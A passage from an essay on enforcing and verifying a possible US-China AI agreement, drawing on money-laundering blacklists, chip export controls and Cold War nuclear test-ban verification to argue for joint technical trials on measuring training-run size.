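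Wagman once chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering. The task force publicly lists countries with weak controls, and foreign banks then treat them with suspicion. Countries often reform to get off the list, whether or not they trust the task force. But most of them depend on foreign banks more than the banks depend on them, and neither the United States nor China is that dependent on the other.

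The United States can restrict the advanced chips that China wants, and China can restrict the rare earth metals that many industries need. But Washington already restricts the chips, and a penalty already in place cannot deter China from cheating. To use chip controls for enforcement, the United States would first have to relax them so that it could threaten to reimpose them. Trachtenberg would probably call that a concession to a government bent on displacing America. Relaxing the controls would also be stronger evidence that Washington wanted the agreement than hotlines or joint statements, because Washington would be giving something up.

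### Technical work before a treaty

Scientists can begin work on verification before governments agree. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, but the Senate delayed approving it, largely because of doubts about whether anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. In 1986 a private American group, working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site while the US government still opposed a complete test ban. In 1988 US and Soviet government teams measured explosions at each other's test sites. Egel and Vaynman credit such joint experiments with changing what both sides thought their instruments could do. The Senate approved the treaty in 1990, along with new verification rules.

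The political opening came from Gorbachev, not from the experiments. He let the Americans in, and a more secretive leader would have kept them out. But once there was an opening, negotiators already had measurements to use and did not have to begin years of research. The AI equivalent would be the joint trials Daley recommends, in which American and Chinese engineers test on harmless models whether they can check the size of a training run without exposing anything else. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even those.
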